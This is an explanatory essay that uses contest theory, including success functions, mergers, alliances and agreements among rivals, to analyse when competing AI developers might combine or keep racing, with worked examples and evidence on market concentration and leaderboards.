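# When rival AI developers merge or cooperate in winner-take-all contests

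## Contests, prizes and the ways rivals can combine

Contest theory is the branch of game theory that studies rivals who spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. Economists first used it to explain how firms lobby for monopoly rights, and later applied it to patent races, wars, lawsuits and cities' bids to host the Olympic Games. Companies and governments developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also commit large sums before anyone knows who will lead, and those that fall behind do not get the money back. Contest theory offers a way to predict when they will merge, form an alliance, agree to slow down or carry on competing.

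### A contest among three developers

A contest is a game in which players spend effort to improve their odds of winning a prize. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, call a contest winner-take-all when a single player gets the whole prize. For example, the players could be three AI developers, A, B and C. Effort is whatever each one spends to get ahead, such as researchers' pay, computer chips and electricity. The prize, V, is worth 100 here, in the same units as effort.

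A success function is a formula that turns everyone's effort into each player's chance of winning. In the simplest one, introduced by the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance equals its share of total effort. Other success functions make a lead count for more or less. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and, measured in the same units, A's effort is 30 while B's and C's are 15 each. A has a one-in-two chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average, so it expects to gain 20 after subtracting its effort. B and C each have a one-in-four chance, worth 25, and expect to gain 10.

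Those three efforts would not last, because B and C would each earn a little more by spending more. The theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of efforts at which no player can gain by changing its own effort alone. Let x be A's effort and Y the combined effort of everyone else. A's expected payoff is

V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and adds V·Y/(x + Y)² to A's expected winnings. A keeps spending until the two are equal. If there are n players, all alike, then Y = (n−1)x, and solving for x gives

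x = (n−1)V/n².

Each player wins with chance 1/n, so each earns V/n − (n−1)V/n², which comes to V/n².

With three developers and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2 and has a payoff of 11.1. No developer can do better by changing only its own spending. If B and C stay at 22.2, A's payoff falls to 8.4 if it cuts its spending to 10, and to 7.4 if it raises it to 40. Together the three spend 66.7, or two thirds of the prize.

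| Number of equal players | Each spends | Each earns | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 75.0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90.0 |

All three developers would be better off spending nothing and drawing lots, but that arrangement is not an equilibrium. If the others spend nothing, a developer can win practically the whole prize with the smallest positive effort. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* make this argument for two nations, and it also applies to three developers. Something outside the game would have to keep them from spending.

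Real developers differ, and their differences reduce total spending. Cornes and Hartley prove that with this success function and m active players, total spending never exceeds (m−1)/m of the prize, and reaches that level only if the active players are identical. Three developers therefore spend at most two thirds of the prize. Weak players may also drop out. By the same method, if A and B are equally efficient and C gets half as much progress or less from each unit of money, C's best choice is to spend nothing, which leaves two players in the contest.

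The baseline's numbers are better for comparing arrangements than for forecasting budgets. In the model, players care only about average winnings, not risk, and effort is purely a cost, whereas AI research also yields products that people use. As Cornes and Hartley note, economists have long complained that Tullock's model seems to predict more spending than they usually observe in lobbying.

### Four arrangements

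The three developers can compete alone, as above, or combine in one of three ways. These arrangements differ in who chooses how much effort to put in, who ends up with the prize, and what a court or other authority could make the parties do.

| Arrangement | Who decides effort | Who owns the prize | What an outside authority can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing alone | Each developer | The winner | No promises exist to enforce |
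| Alliance of A and B against C | A and B, separately | A and B, who must still divide it | Perhaps the division of the prize; hardly the effort, which partners cannot easily see |
| Merger of A and B | The single owner | The merged company | Ownership and control, through company law |
| Agreement among A, B and C | All three jointly, and the contest stops | All three, in shares they negotiate | Between companies, a contract that antitrust law permits; between states, very little |

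Alliances and mergers create different incentives in a contest. Suppose A and B have agreed to split the prize equally. If A spends more, the alliance is more likely to win, but A bears the whole expense and gets only half the benefit. Each would therefore prefer that the other did the spending. In his survey *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, Bloch (2010) gives two reasons why alliances are weak. Members get only a fraction of the prize, possibly after a second fight over it, and each is tempted to free-ride, contributing less while benefiting from a partner's effort. A merged company avoids both problems, at least in principle, because one owner pays for all the effort and keeps all the winnings.

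An agreement among all the rivals, which economists call the grand coalition, differs from other agreements because it leaves no opponent. If the three developers stop competing and divide the prize equally, each gets 33.3 instead of 11.1. Bloch stresses how large this gap is and observes that it reverses the usual puzzle, since the theory has to explain why universal peace does not always prevail. Part of the explanation is that such agreements can be hard to enforce. For companies, antitrust law limits which promises are lawful, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats that law as the foundation for any joint work between leading AI developers. States have no court above them that can compel them to keep a treaty.

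### Is advanced AI winner-take-all?

The strength of all these incentives depends on how much the winner gets and how little is left for the others. Many people who write about advanced AI expect one developer or country to take nearly everything, mainly because AI can now help build better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that AI carried out with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

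This feedback could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose capability, on some measure, doubles every six months. A rival six months behind has half the leader's capability, and that ratio stays the same as long as the pace holds. If AI-driven research cuts the doubling time to one month, a rival still six months behind has 1/64 of the leader's capability. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

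There are also commercial reasons to expect the early leader to stay ahead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list three sources of first-mover advantage: users generate data that improves the model, a developer with a better internal model builds the next one sooner, and customers who have fitted an AI agent to their work find it hard to switch. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a risk that one firm comes to dominate the market and that this market concentration then becomes concentration of power. But first-mover advantage can be partial. In Choi and colleagues' model, the early entrant gets a larger share of the market and the late one still gets some, with winner-takes-all as the extreme case.

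The argument also has a military version. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI-driven progress that packs years of advances into months, to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A state that lost such a contest might lose far more than the money it spent. Chan and colleagues also list factors that could reduce the advantage: AI may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, experiments and supply chains take time, and the technology may spread to rivals.

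*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues, however, that no developer can take the whole market today, because large models are close to a commodity. It adds that governments have a motive to keep several suppliers in business, since a government with only one capable vendor has no leverage over that vendor.

There is fairly strong evidence that rival AI developers are closely matched. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th, 20th and 50th models shrank by 53%, 61% and 66% respectively. The number of separate developers within 100 rating points of the top grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not just due to leaders releasing more models. Developers also tended to improve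 more in categories where they were further behind, with each additional 10 points behind the best rival associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

The lead has also shifted between developers. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), it passed from OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 to Google, and then to Anthropic by spring. In August, SpaceX's newest model roughly matched one of OpenAI's best, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). On 27 October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on its general index, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. Three weeks later, Google had a model at 60 and OpenAI had just passed it (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).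 Which developer leads also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

The evidence is less clear for followers that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that their lag behind the best closed models fell from nearly 10 months around December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026 to base 60% of it on private tests or held-out answers, open-weight models went from 3 points behind to 12. Some of the apparent catching up may have come from the choice of tests.

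The objection looks right about the market in today's models, but it proves much less about the prize that worries Ord and Chan's group, because a leaderboard of users' preferences does not measure how fast a developer's AI improves its own successor. The two sides disagree about one quantity, the returns to investment. Raman and colleagues show that rivals converge if those returns diminish and developers direct their improvements at their own gaps. The winner-take-all argument instead requires AI to add to the research workforce faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this balance with a number that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Those estimates come from limited historical data and describe what would happen after full automation. The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing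 power would stop the process. A close race in 2026 is compatible with a runaway leader later, though the rankings do not show one yet.

In the textbook chapter *An introduction to contests*, the success function gives either each player's chance of winning the whole prize or, if the prize is divisible, each player's share of it. Players who care only about average payoffs value a one-third chance of 100 the same as a guaranteed 33.3, so the baseline is the same in both cases and an analyst can begin without deciding which one applies.

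### The questions to answer, in order

1. Who are the contestants? Companies and countries give opposite pictures. In the supply-chain analysis *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a standard index of concentration, on which 1,800 marks a highly concentrated market, stood at about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025. Grouped by nationality, the same kind of index reached about 5,539 in 2026, nearly all of it the United States and China.

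2. What is the success function? Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, found that whether a merger pays depends on how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning, on the number of contestants, and on how the contest runs after the merger.

3. What resources does each contestant have? The baseline lets everyone spend as much as it likes. In a two-player contest for 100, each would spend 25. If one has only 10, it spends all 10, and the richer player answers with 21.6 and wins about two times in three.

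4. How will the winners share the prize? A rule that rewards effort makes allies work harder, while an equal split invites free-riding. The members must also believe that the rule will still bind once they have won.

5. What harm would the contestants share? In the plain contest a loser forfeits its effort and nothing else. An AI catastrophe could destroy the winner's stake along with everyone else's, which changes what each developer gains by hurrying.

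6. What can the parties observe, and what can anyone enforce? This comes last because the earlier answers show who would profit from breaking a deal, and by how much. The wording of the deal matters too. Bloch reports an early estimate that only 27% of allied states honoured their commitments. Later researchers, who checked the exact conditions in each treaty, put the figure closer to 75%.

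## Choosing the success function and testing whether pooled resources win more

Whether two developers win more often by pooling their chips and researchers than they would separately depends on the success function, so an analyst has to choose one before testing a merger or an alliance. The test is simplest when resources are fixed. Each developer commits all its computing power and staff, and only who joins whom changes. When developers also choose how much to spend, combining often becomes less attractive, so a combination that fails this simple test starts at a disadvantage.

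### Three success functions

In the ratio form, developer i's chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / Σxⱼʳ,

where xᵢ is its effort, the sum runs over all contestants, and r is the decisiveness of the contest. Setting r to 1 gives Tullock's function. If A puts in twice as much effort as its only rival, it wins 59% of the time at r = 0.5, 67% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 2. Only the ratio counts, so 2 against 1 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000.

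In the difference form the chance is

pᵢ = exp(κxᵢ) / Σexp(κxⱼ),

and only the gap between efforts counts. Take κ = 0.05. A developer with 30 units wins 68% of the time against a rival with 15, and a developer with 115 also wins 68% of the time against a rival with 100. Under the ratio form with r = 1, the same two leads give 67% and 53%. The two forms can therefore agree almost perfectly on one contest and disagree badly on the next.

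As decisiveness rises, both forms approach the all-pay auction, in which the developer with the highest effort is certain to win, however small its lead. In the ratio form, a developer that puts in 10% more effort than its only rival wins 52% of the time at r = 1, 72% at r = 10 and 99% at r = 50.

Decisiveness can be read as the absence of luck. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) surveys ways of deriving these formulas from a simple model in which each player's performance combines effort with a random shock and the best performance wins. A shock that adds to effort and follows a particular bell-like distribution gives the difference form, while one that multiplies effort and follows a related distribution gives the ratio form. In both cases a low r or κ means a noisy contest, and at zero the outcome is pure chance.

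The two forms can also describe the same contest. Because exp(κ·ln x) equals x to the power κ, a difference-form contest in the logarithm of computing power is a ratio-form contest in computing power. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points to a model's test score, and that the gap in scores determines each developer's chance of winning. The contest then has the difference form if effort is measured in points and the ratio form if it is measured in chips.

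To test a merger, an analyst should put into the formula a quantity that the partners can add together, such as chips. Two developers with 100,000 chips each have 200,000 between them, but two models that each score 60 on a test do not make one that scores 120. The same applies to models of arrival dates, such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which uses the difference form with a κ fitted to an assumed racing speed.

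### The case for the difference form

Most work on contests uses the ratio form. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that economists had neglected the difference form. He pointed out that under the ratio form, a player that spends nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent spends anything, whereas nations that surrender often keep something, if only because the victor finds it expensive to locate and carry off all the spoils. Under the difference form with κ = 0.04, a player that spends nothing against an opponent's 50 still has a 12% chance of winning, or keeps 12% of a divisible prize.

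Hirshleifer also looked at where extra effort raises the chance of winning most. Military experience suggests that the gain is largest when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form fits this pattern because its curve is steepest at equal efforts, which is never true of the ratio form. With r = 2 and an opponent's effort at 100, the ratio curve is steepest when a player's effort is 58 and the player wins only a quarter of the time. When r is 1 or less, the returns to effort diminish from the start. He cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War whose curves were steepest only slightly away from equality.

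The third argument concerns peace, where both players spend nothing. This is never an equilibrium under the ratio form, but it can be under the difference form, because a player that starts spending gains only a little. Take a prize of 100 and κ = 0.04. If both players spend nothing, the first unit of effort raises a player's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1. Neither player gains by moving, and each keeps an expected 50. It is also possible for only one player to spend. If the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other, the player who values it more spends 65.8 and wins 93% of the time, while the other spends nothing and wins the remaining 7%.

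Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited clashes on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires. By analogy, a market has refuges if a trailing developer can retreat to government contracts or a specialised industry, while a contest to be the first to automate AI research may have very few.

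When players value the prize differently and each unit of effort costs the same, the difference form has no equilibrium in which both choose a definite positive effort. Jia and colleagues say economists use the form less because it lacks such equilibria in many standard models. That is a reason of convenience, and an analyst who holds resources fixed can ignore it.

### What each formula assumes

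Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, showed which general properties imply which formula. The most important property is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two contestants depend only on their own efforts. If A is twice as likely to win as B when C is in the contest, A must still be twice as likely to win when C leaves. Together with milder conditions, such as that more effort helps and that players' names don't matter, this property implies that player i's chance of winning is f(xᵢ)/Σf(xⱼ) for some increasing function f. Both the ratio form and the difference form have this structure.

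One further property separates the ratio form from the difference form. The ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves all the chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves them unchanged.

An analyst can choose between the ratio and difference forms by asking someone who knows the industry how A's chance of winning would change in two cases. Suppose A has 200,000 chips, B has 100,000, and A wins two times in three. If both double their stocks, A's chance stays at 67% under the ratio form but rises to 80% under the difference form, because the gap has doubled. If each instead adds 100,000 chips, A's chance stays the same under the difference form but falls to 60% under the ratio form with r = 1.

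Independence should be questioned more than it usually is, because a merger changes the number of contestants and the formula has to predict the result. Jia and colleagues note that some empirical studies find that the property fails in many real contests. It may also fail in the market for AI. *State of AI* (2026) studies usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many developers' models. It finds two distinct segments, with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic attracting high-value work at high prices and open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen handling large volumes cheaply. If a cheap open model left the market, its users would probably go mostly to other cheap models. That would change the odds between a cheap developer and an expensive one, which independence rules out.

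### Pooling fixed resources

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, considered three players with given resources and asked when two of them would join against the third. They do so if and only if the success function has increasing returns. The reason takes one step of algebra. Let a, b and c be the three players' resources. If A and B stay apart, one or other of them wins with chance

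[f(a) + f(b)] / [f(a) + f(b) + f(c)].

If they pool, their chance is

f(a + b) / [f(a + b) + f(c)].

The pooled chance is larger exactly when f(a + b) > f(a) + f(b), which in the ratio form means r > 1. Some models of patent races also allow for nobody winning. This doesn't change the condition, because that possibility enters the formula in the same way as another outsider.

Three equal developers with one unit each make the simplest case. Two of them acting alone win two thirds of the time between them.

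| Success function | Two developers apart | The same two pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Ratio form, r = 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ratio form, r = 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Difference form, κ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Difference form, κ = ln 2 (0.69) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Difference form, κ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| All-pay auction | 0.67 | 1.00 |

When the two developers compete separately, the odds that one of them beats the outsider are 2 to 1, because there are two of them. In all these results, pooling therefore improves their odds only if doubling one developer's resources more than doubles its odds against the outsider. In the difference form, a lead of one unit multiplies the odds by exp(κ), so pooling makes no difference at κ = ln 2.

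At r = 1, merging does not change the partners' combined chance of winning. Jia and colleagues describe a result by Baye and Hoppe that an innovation tournament is equivalent to a ratio-form contest with r = 1 when firms pay for research trials, each trial is an independent draw, and the best idea wins. If three firms run ten trials each, two of them together have a two-thirds chance of holding the best idea, whether or not they merge. In the patent races that Baye and Hoppe matched to the ratio form, r is at most 1 because each firm's research has constant or diminishing returns, so pooling either leaves the combined chance unchanged or reduces it. If AI research consisted only of running more independent experiments, combining budgets would therefore not raise the chance of winning. It would have to bring some advantage of size, such as a training run that neither partner could afford alone.

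In the difference form, pooling can also lower the partners' joint chance of winning. A contestant with no resources still has f(0) = 1, which gives it some chance of winning. Two separate developers each get this baseline, but a merged developer gets it only once. If three developers had no resources, each would win a third of the time, and if two of them merged, their joint chance would fall from 67% to 50%. Pooling with a small partner may not add enough resources to make up for this loss. With κ = 1, a developer with one unit gains by pooling with another that has one unit, but the pair loses if the partner has less than about 0.46. Whether this effect occurs in practice depends on whether a tiny laboratory might stumble on the decisive idea. If it might, a merger that closed the laboratory would forfeit that chance.

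The threshold also depends on scale. If each of the three developers had two units instead of one, pooling would benefit the developers that merge for κ above 0.35. In an industry where everyone's resources grow quickly, a difference form with a constant κ would predict that mergers that are not beneficial this year will be next year, even if nobody's relative position has changed. Under the ratio form, growth alone does not affect whether a merger is beneficial.

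### Who joins whom

When resources are unequal, the partners need some way to divide the prize. In Skaperdas's model, if the alliance wins, its two members compete for the prize in a second contest with the same resources and success function. As an example, suppose A has 5 units, B has 3 and C has 2, with r = 2.

| Arrangement | A (5 units) | B (3 units) | C (2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three apart | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
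| B and C against A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A and B against C | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| A and C against B | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

B and C together match A, so they win half the time. When they win, they fight each other, and B beats C with odds of 9 to 4. B's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.35 and C's is 0.15. If either had allied with A instead, B's chance would have been only 0.25 and C's only 0.12. The two weaker developers therefore choose each other, although A would gain from allying with either.

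Joining an alliance multiplies both members' original chances by the same factor, because the second contest divides the winnings in proportion to those chances. The factor is 1.46 for B and C, 1.11 for A and C, and 1.05 for A and B. Both members of the pair with the highest factor therefore prefer that alliance, and no third party can tempt either of them away by offering the same terms. A has little to offer because it was already likely to win, and extra resources cannot raise a high chance by much.

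Bloch reports that with a ratio form in which pooling raises the allies' combined chance of winning, the two weakest of three players always form the alliance. Being strongest can be a disadvantage. In an example he takes from Tan and Wang, the resources are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, again with r = 2. The strongest player would win 55% of the time if all three competed separately, but wins 42% once the other two combine. The middle player then has the best chance, at 50%, because it is more likely to win the fight within the alliance.

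Tan and Wang also studied contests with four players. If the strongest has more resources than the two weakest combined, as with 6, 3, 2 and 1.5, the other three unite against it. If they win, the two weakest then unite against the second-strongest. If the strongest has less than the two weakest combined, as with 4, 3, 2.5 and 2, two pairs form instead.

A player may join an alliance even though it knows it will have to fight its partner next. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) finds the same behaviour in a model of an authoritarian regime, where three agents share the spoils of office according to their power and two can combine to remove the third. In both models, the partners prefer an uncertain later fight to a worse one now. A laboratory experiment by Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) gives some support to the idea that strength discourages alliances, although for a different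 reason. Players in the experiment chose their effort, and weakly motivated players sought alliances in order to free-ride, while strongly motivated ones preferred to stand alone.

The rule that the weak join against the strong does not hold for every success function. With the same resources of 5, 3 and 2, but the difference form with κ = 0.25, the three developers win with chances of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23 when apart. If B and C combine, both do worse, with chances of 0.28 and 0.22. If A and B combine, both do better, with chances of 0.51 and 0.31, so the two strongest now choose each other and leave the weakest out. Bloch's general condition for the weakest pair to form under the difference form requires κ to be at least 0.36 for these resources. The pattern reverses because combining means giving up a free ticket, and B and C have the most to lose by doing so.

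In the all-pay auction, the result is very sensitive to A's resources. B and C together tie with A and win half the time, but if A had slightly more than 5 units, they would never win and would have no reason to combine. Even at a tie, C gains nothing if the partners fight each other afterwards, because B would certainly beat it. A weak partner in a very decisive contest therefore needs a credible promise of a share.

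### Noise

More luck in a contest sometimes appears to help alliances. *The Role of Noise in Alliance Formation and Collusion in Conflicts* (Boudreau, Sanders and Shunda, 2017) studies three players who choose how much to spend, two of whom are allies and split the prize equally. The alliance makes both members better off when the contest is very noisy, with r below about 0.245. Skaperdas's condition, by contrast, requires r above 1.

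The two results differ mainly because the allies combine their efforts in different ways. Skaperdas adds the allies' resources and then raises the total to the power r. Boudreau and colleagues raise each ally's effort to the power r and then add, so the numerator is x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ. Skaperdas's allies therefore run one large research programme, while those in Boudreau and colleagues' model run two and share the winnings. In a noisy contest, where r is below 1, two separate efforts count for more than one pooled effort of the same total size. At r = 0.245, two separate efforts of one unit count for 2, while a pooled effort of two units counts for 1.19.

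The benefit in the noisy case is very small. With a prize of 100 and r = 0.1, the formulas give each ally 31.2, compared with 31.1 if it competes alone. If the allies fight over the prize after winning, no alliance benefits its members at any r up to 1. The benefit also disappears when noise is modeled as a constant added to each player's effort, because the allies' efforts are then perfect substitutes and each leaves the effort to the other. These results are only a weak reason to expect alliances, though they do justify asking what kind of luck an AI contest involves.

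### What would identify the function for AI

Nobody appears to have estimated a success function for AI development directly. The closest example comes from wars. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, built a formula that includes the difference and ratio forms as special cases, with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and approaches 1 for the ratio form. He estimated that parameter at 1.13, close to the ratio form, using data on 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and measuring effort by the number of soldiers. The ratio form also fitted better than the difference form when he estimated each separately.

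His estimates of decisiveness matter more for mergers. He found that r was about 0.70 for the seventeenth-century battles and about 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. Even allowing for statistical error, the first estimate is below 1 and the second is above it. If two of three equal sides pool their resources, the first estimate implies that their joint chance of winning falls from 67% to 62%, while the second implies that it rises to 91%. The comparison is not exact, because the later data give ratios of combat power, not numbers of soldiers. Still, someone who applied the exponent from one kind of war to the other would be wrong about whether pooling helps or hurts.

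Computing power is the natural measure of effort in AI, and the ratio form suits it better than the difference form. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the computing power behind frontier models grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period it covers. With growth on that scale, a difference form that uses raw computing power and a fixed κ produces implausibly extreme odds. If 2 units against 1 gave odds of 2 to 1 at the start, 10,000 units against 5,000 would give odds of 2^5,000 to 1 at the end. The difference form remains reasonable for test scores or arrival dates, which stay within a narrow range.

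The same study finds that higher training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier, which suggests that luck and private know-how matter relatively little there. This does not show that r is high, because much of that explanatory power comes from the enormous growth in compute over time, whereas a merger of equals only doubles compute. The study also finds large differences in how efficiently individual developers and models turn compute into performance, which could easily decide the outcome between rivals with similar budgets.

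A model's score can show diminishing returns to computing power even when r is above 1, because r also depends on how large differences in score are compared with the luck in the contest. Evidence on scores alone, however precise, therefore cannot establish whether pooling helps. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 10 points to a model's score, so that each extra chip adds less than the one before. If a developer with a 10-point lead wins 73% of head-to-head contests, r is 1.4 and pooling raises the partners' combined chance of winning. With twice as much luck, the same lead wins 62% of the time, r is 0.7, and pooling does not raise that chance.

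A record of who won when rivals had clearly unequal computing power would settle the value of r. If a developer with twice its rival's compute wins about 67% of the time, r is about 1. A win rate of 80% would mean r = 2, and 59% would mean r = 0.5. The value may differ from one prize to another. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested frontier models with more compute to use while answering. This helped substantially on hard mathematics, expert-level questions and cyberattack tasks, and much less on health questions and two software engineering tests. These results measure gains for individual models, not odds between rivals, but they suggest that pooled compute would help more in a contest for a cyber advantage than in one for medical customers.

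**Persistence of leads.** A long-lasting lead might mean that the contest is decisive, or only that the leader keeps outspending everyone else. Frequent changes of leader, like the recent ones among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are just as ambiguous. If the three had similar resources, such changes would be common at almost any r short of the all-pay limit, so only upsets between unequal developers provide much information about r. With just 10% more resources than a single rival, a developer wins 52% of the time at r = 1 and 55% at r = 2, and telling those two values apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 1,800 independent contests.

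Effort also depends on the standings, and Jia and colleagues warn that this feedback biases estimates. They describe a study of professional basketball that excluded the final weeks of the season and games already decided after three quarters, because teams no longer tried equally hard. Raman and colleagues' finding that AI developers improve most where they trail points to the same problem, which would also arise if investment flows to whichever developer has just released the best model. Jia and colleagues add that researchers usually have to approximate effort with something they can observe, which adds more error. For AI, that measure would be published or estimated compute, which would miss whatever a developer spends on unreleased models.

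If the prize is revenue, the success function describes how customers divide among developers, and r measures how strongly they favour the better product. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found in a user survey that 82.4% used two or more AI assistants and 52.9% used three or more. This points to a divided prize and a modest r, though the sample was more technical than the general public. Businesses building on AI models look more committed to a single model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month it covers, and that the typical application sent all its traffic to one.

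That kind of commitment can still weaken. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, despite costing around six times as much as open models with about 90% of their performance. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had 23%. The two figures do not cover exactly the same models, but the shift is too large for that to explain all of it. *State of AI*, which also used OpenRouter data, had found that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand.

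*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* finds that concentration among model developers on OpenRouter rose by 72% when measured in dollars instead of volume. The leader's advantage therefore appears to be growing if the prize is revenue, but shrinking if it is the volume of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent and probably change models more slowly. Estimates of r from OpenRouter are therefore likely to be too high for the market as a whole.

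Easy switching makes each month's contest more decisive, because customers move quickly to the best model, but it also makes the prize smaller, because they can leave again the following month. A forecast of a single permanent winner depends on both a decisive contest (a high r) and a lasting prize, and the switching data only weakly support that combination.

### When the wrong function reverses the prediction

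On this evidence, the ratio form in computing power is the better starting point for AI, and r could lie on either side of 1. This uncertainty matters because the predicted effect of a merger changes sign at r = 1. Suppose a regulator is reviewing a merger of two equal developers that face one equal rival. At r = 0.5, the merger lowers the pair's joint chance of winning by 8 percentage points, which could reassure a regulator worried about dominance. If only r changes, to 2, the same merger raises that chance by 13 points.

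The choice between forms can also change which developers become partners, as the contest among developers with 5, 3 and 2 units showed. We would expect the second and third developers to join against the leader under the ratio form with r = 2, but the leader to join the second under the difference form with κ = 0.25. The choice of form matters outside mergers too. *The Robustness of ‘Enemy-of-My-Enemy-is-My-Friend’ Alliances*, a study of two players who each fight a common opponent, notes that models using the ratio form with r = 1 typically give qualitatively different results from those using the all-pay auction.

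A forecast of a merger or alliance should state the value of r it uses and the value at which its conclusion would change. If the conclusion holds from r = 0.5 to r = 2, the choice of function hardly matters. If it changes at r = 1, the most useful next step is to count how often the smaller developer won in contests between developers with very different amounts of computing power.

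## Testing a merger and an alliance when each developer chooses its effort

With fixed resources and r = 1, two of three equal developers have a combined two-thirds chance of winning, whether or not they merge. When developers choose how much to spend, however, a merged company spends less than the two developers did separately, its rival spends slightly more, and the pair's chance of winning drops to one half. The merger can still be profitable, because the savings may be worth more than the lost chance of winning. An alliance, in which the partners keep choosing their effort separately, does worse than a merger in the same contest.

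### Mergers between equal developers

Take a prize of 100 and r = 1. Each of n equal players earns V/n², so m of them earn mV/n² between them. If those m players merge, n − m + 1 contestants remain, and the merged company earns

V/(n − m + 1)².

The merger pays if this is more than mV/n².

| Who merges | Merging players together, before | Merged company, after | Each outsider, before | Each outsider, after |
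|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 22.2 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
| Two of four | 12.5 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 11.1 |
| Three of four | 18.8 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 |
| Two of five | 8.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Four of five | 16.0 | 25.0 | 4.0 | 25.0 |
| Eight of ten | 8.0 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 11.1 |

Two contestants gain by merging when there are three equal contestants in total, but not when there are four or more. With ten, at least eight would have to merge at once to gain.

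The merged company spends less because its owner gains nothing when one half of the company takes some of the other half's chance of winning. When A and B compete, extra spending by A raises its chance of winning partly by lowering B's, and A has no reason to care about B's loss.

If C kept spending 22.2, the merged company would cut the pair's spending from 44.4 to 24.9 and earn 27.9. But C now faces less opposition, so an extra unit of effort raises its chance of winning by more than before. It increases its spending to 25, and the merged company ends up earning 25. Compared with the original contest, A and B lose 16.7 in expected winnings and save 19.4 in spending. C wins half the time instead of a third and spends only 2.8 more. It gains 13.9, five times the pair's gain, although it took no part in the merger.

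With four developers, A and B lose by merging because C and D respond by spending more. If C and D kept their spending at 18.8 each, the merger would raise A and B's joint payoff from 12.5 to 15.0. Instead, C and D each raise their spending to 22.2, and the merged company earns 11.1.

### Why each developer would rather that others merged

Among three equal developers, A earns 11.1 if nobody merges, 12.5 if it owns half of a merged company, and 25 if B and C merge without it. The same payoffs apply to B and C, so each developer gains from a merger between any two of them but gains most when the other two merge.

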